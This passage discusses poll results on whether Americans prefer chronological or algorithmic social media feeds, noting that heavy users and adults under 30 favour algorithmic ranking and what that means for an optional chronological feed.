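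Polls suggest that many Americans would prefer a chronological feed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% preferred one, while 26% preferred an algorithmic feed. In another YouGov poll, the figures were 51% and 24%, and only 4% preferred a feed chosen by editors or an appointed user. What people say they prefer may differ from what they would use, as it does with individual posts. Only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X were using the chronological feed when they joined the study, although X's default setting may explain much of that.

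The heaviest users in the first poll, by contrast, preferred the algorithm to the chronological feed, by 44% to 38%. In the other poll, adults under 30 favoured the algorithm by 51% to 30%. Heavy users may have come to like the ranking, or people who like it may spend more time online. If users act on these preferences, an optional chronological feed will mainly attract lighter users, and the people who see the most ranked posts will keep seeing them.
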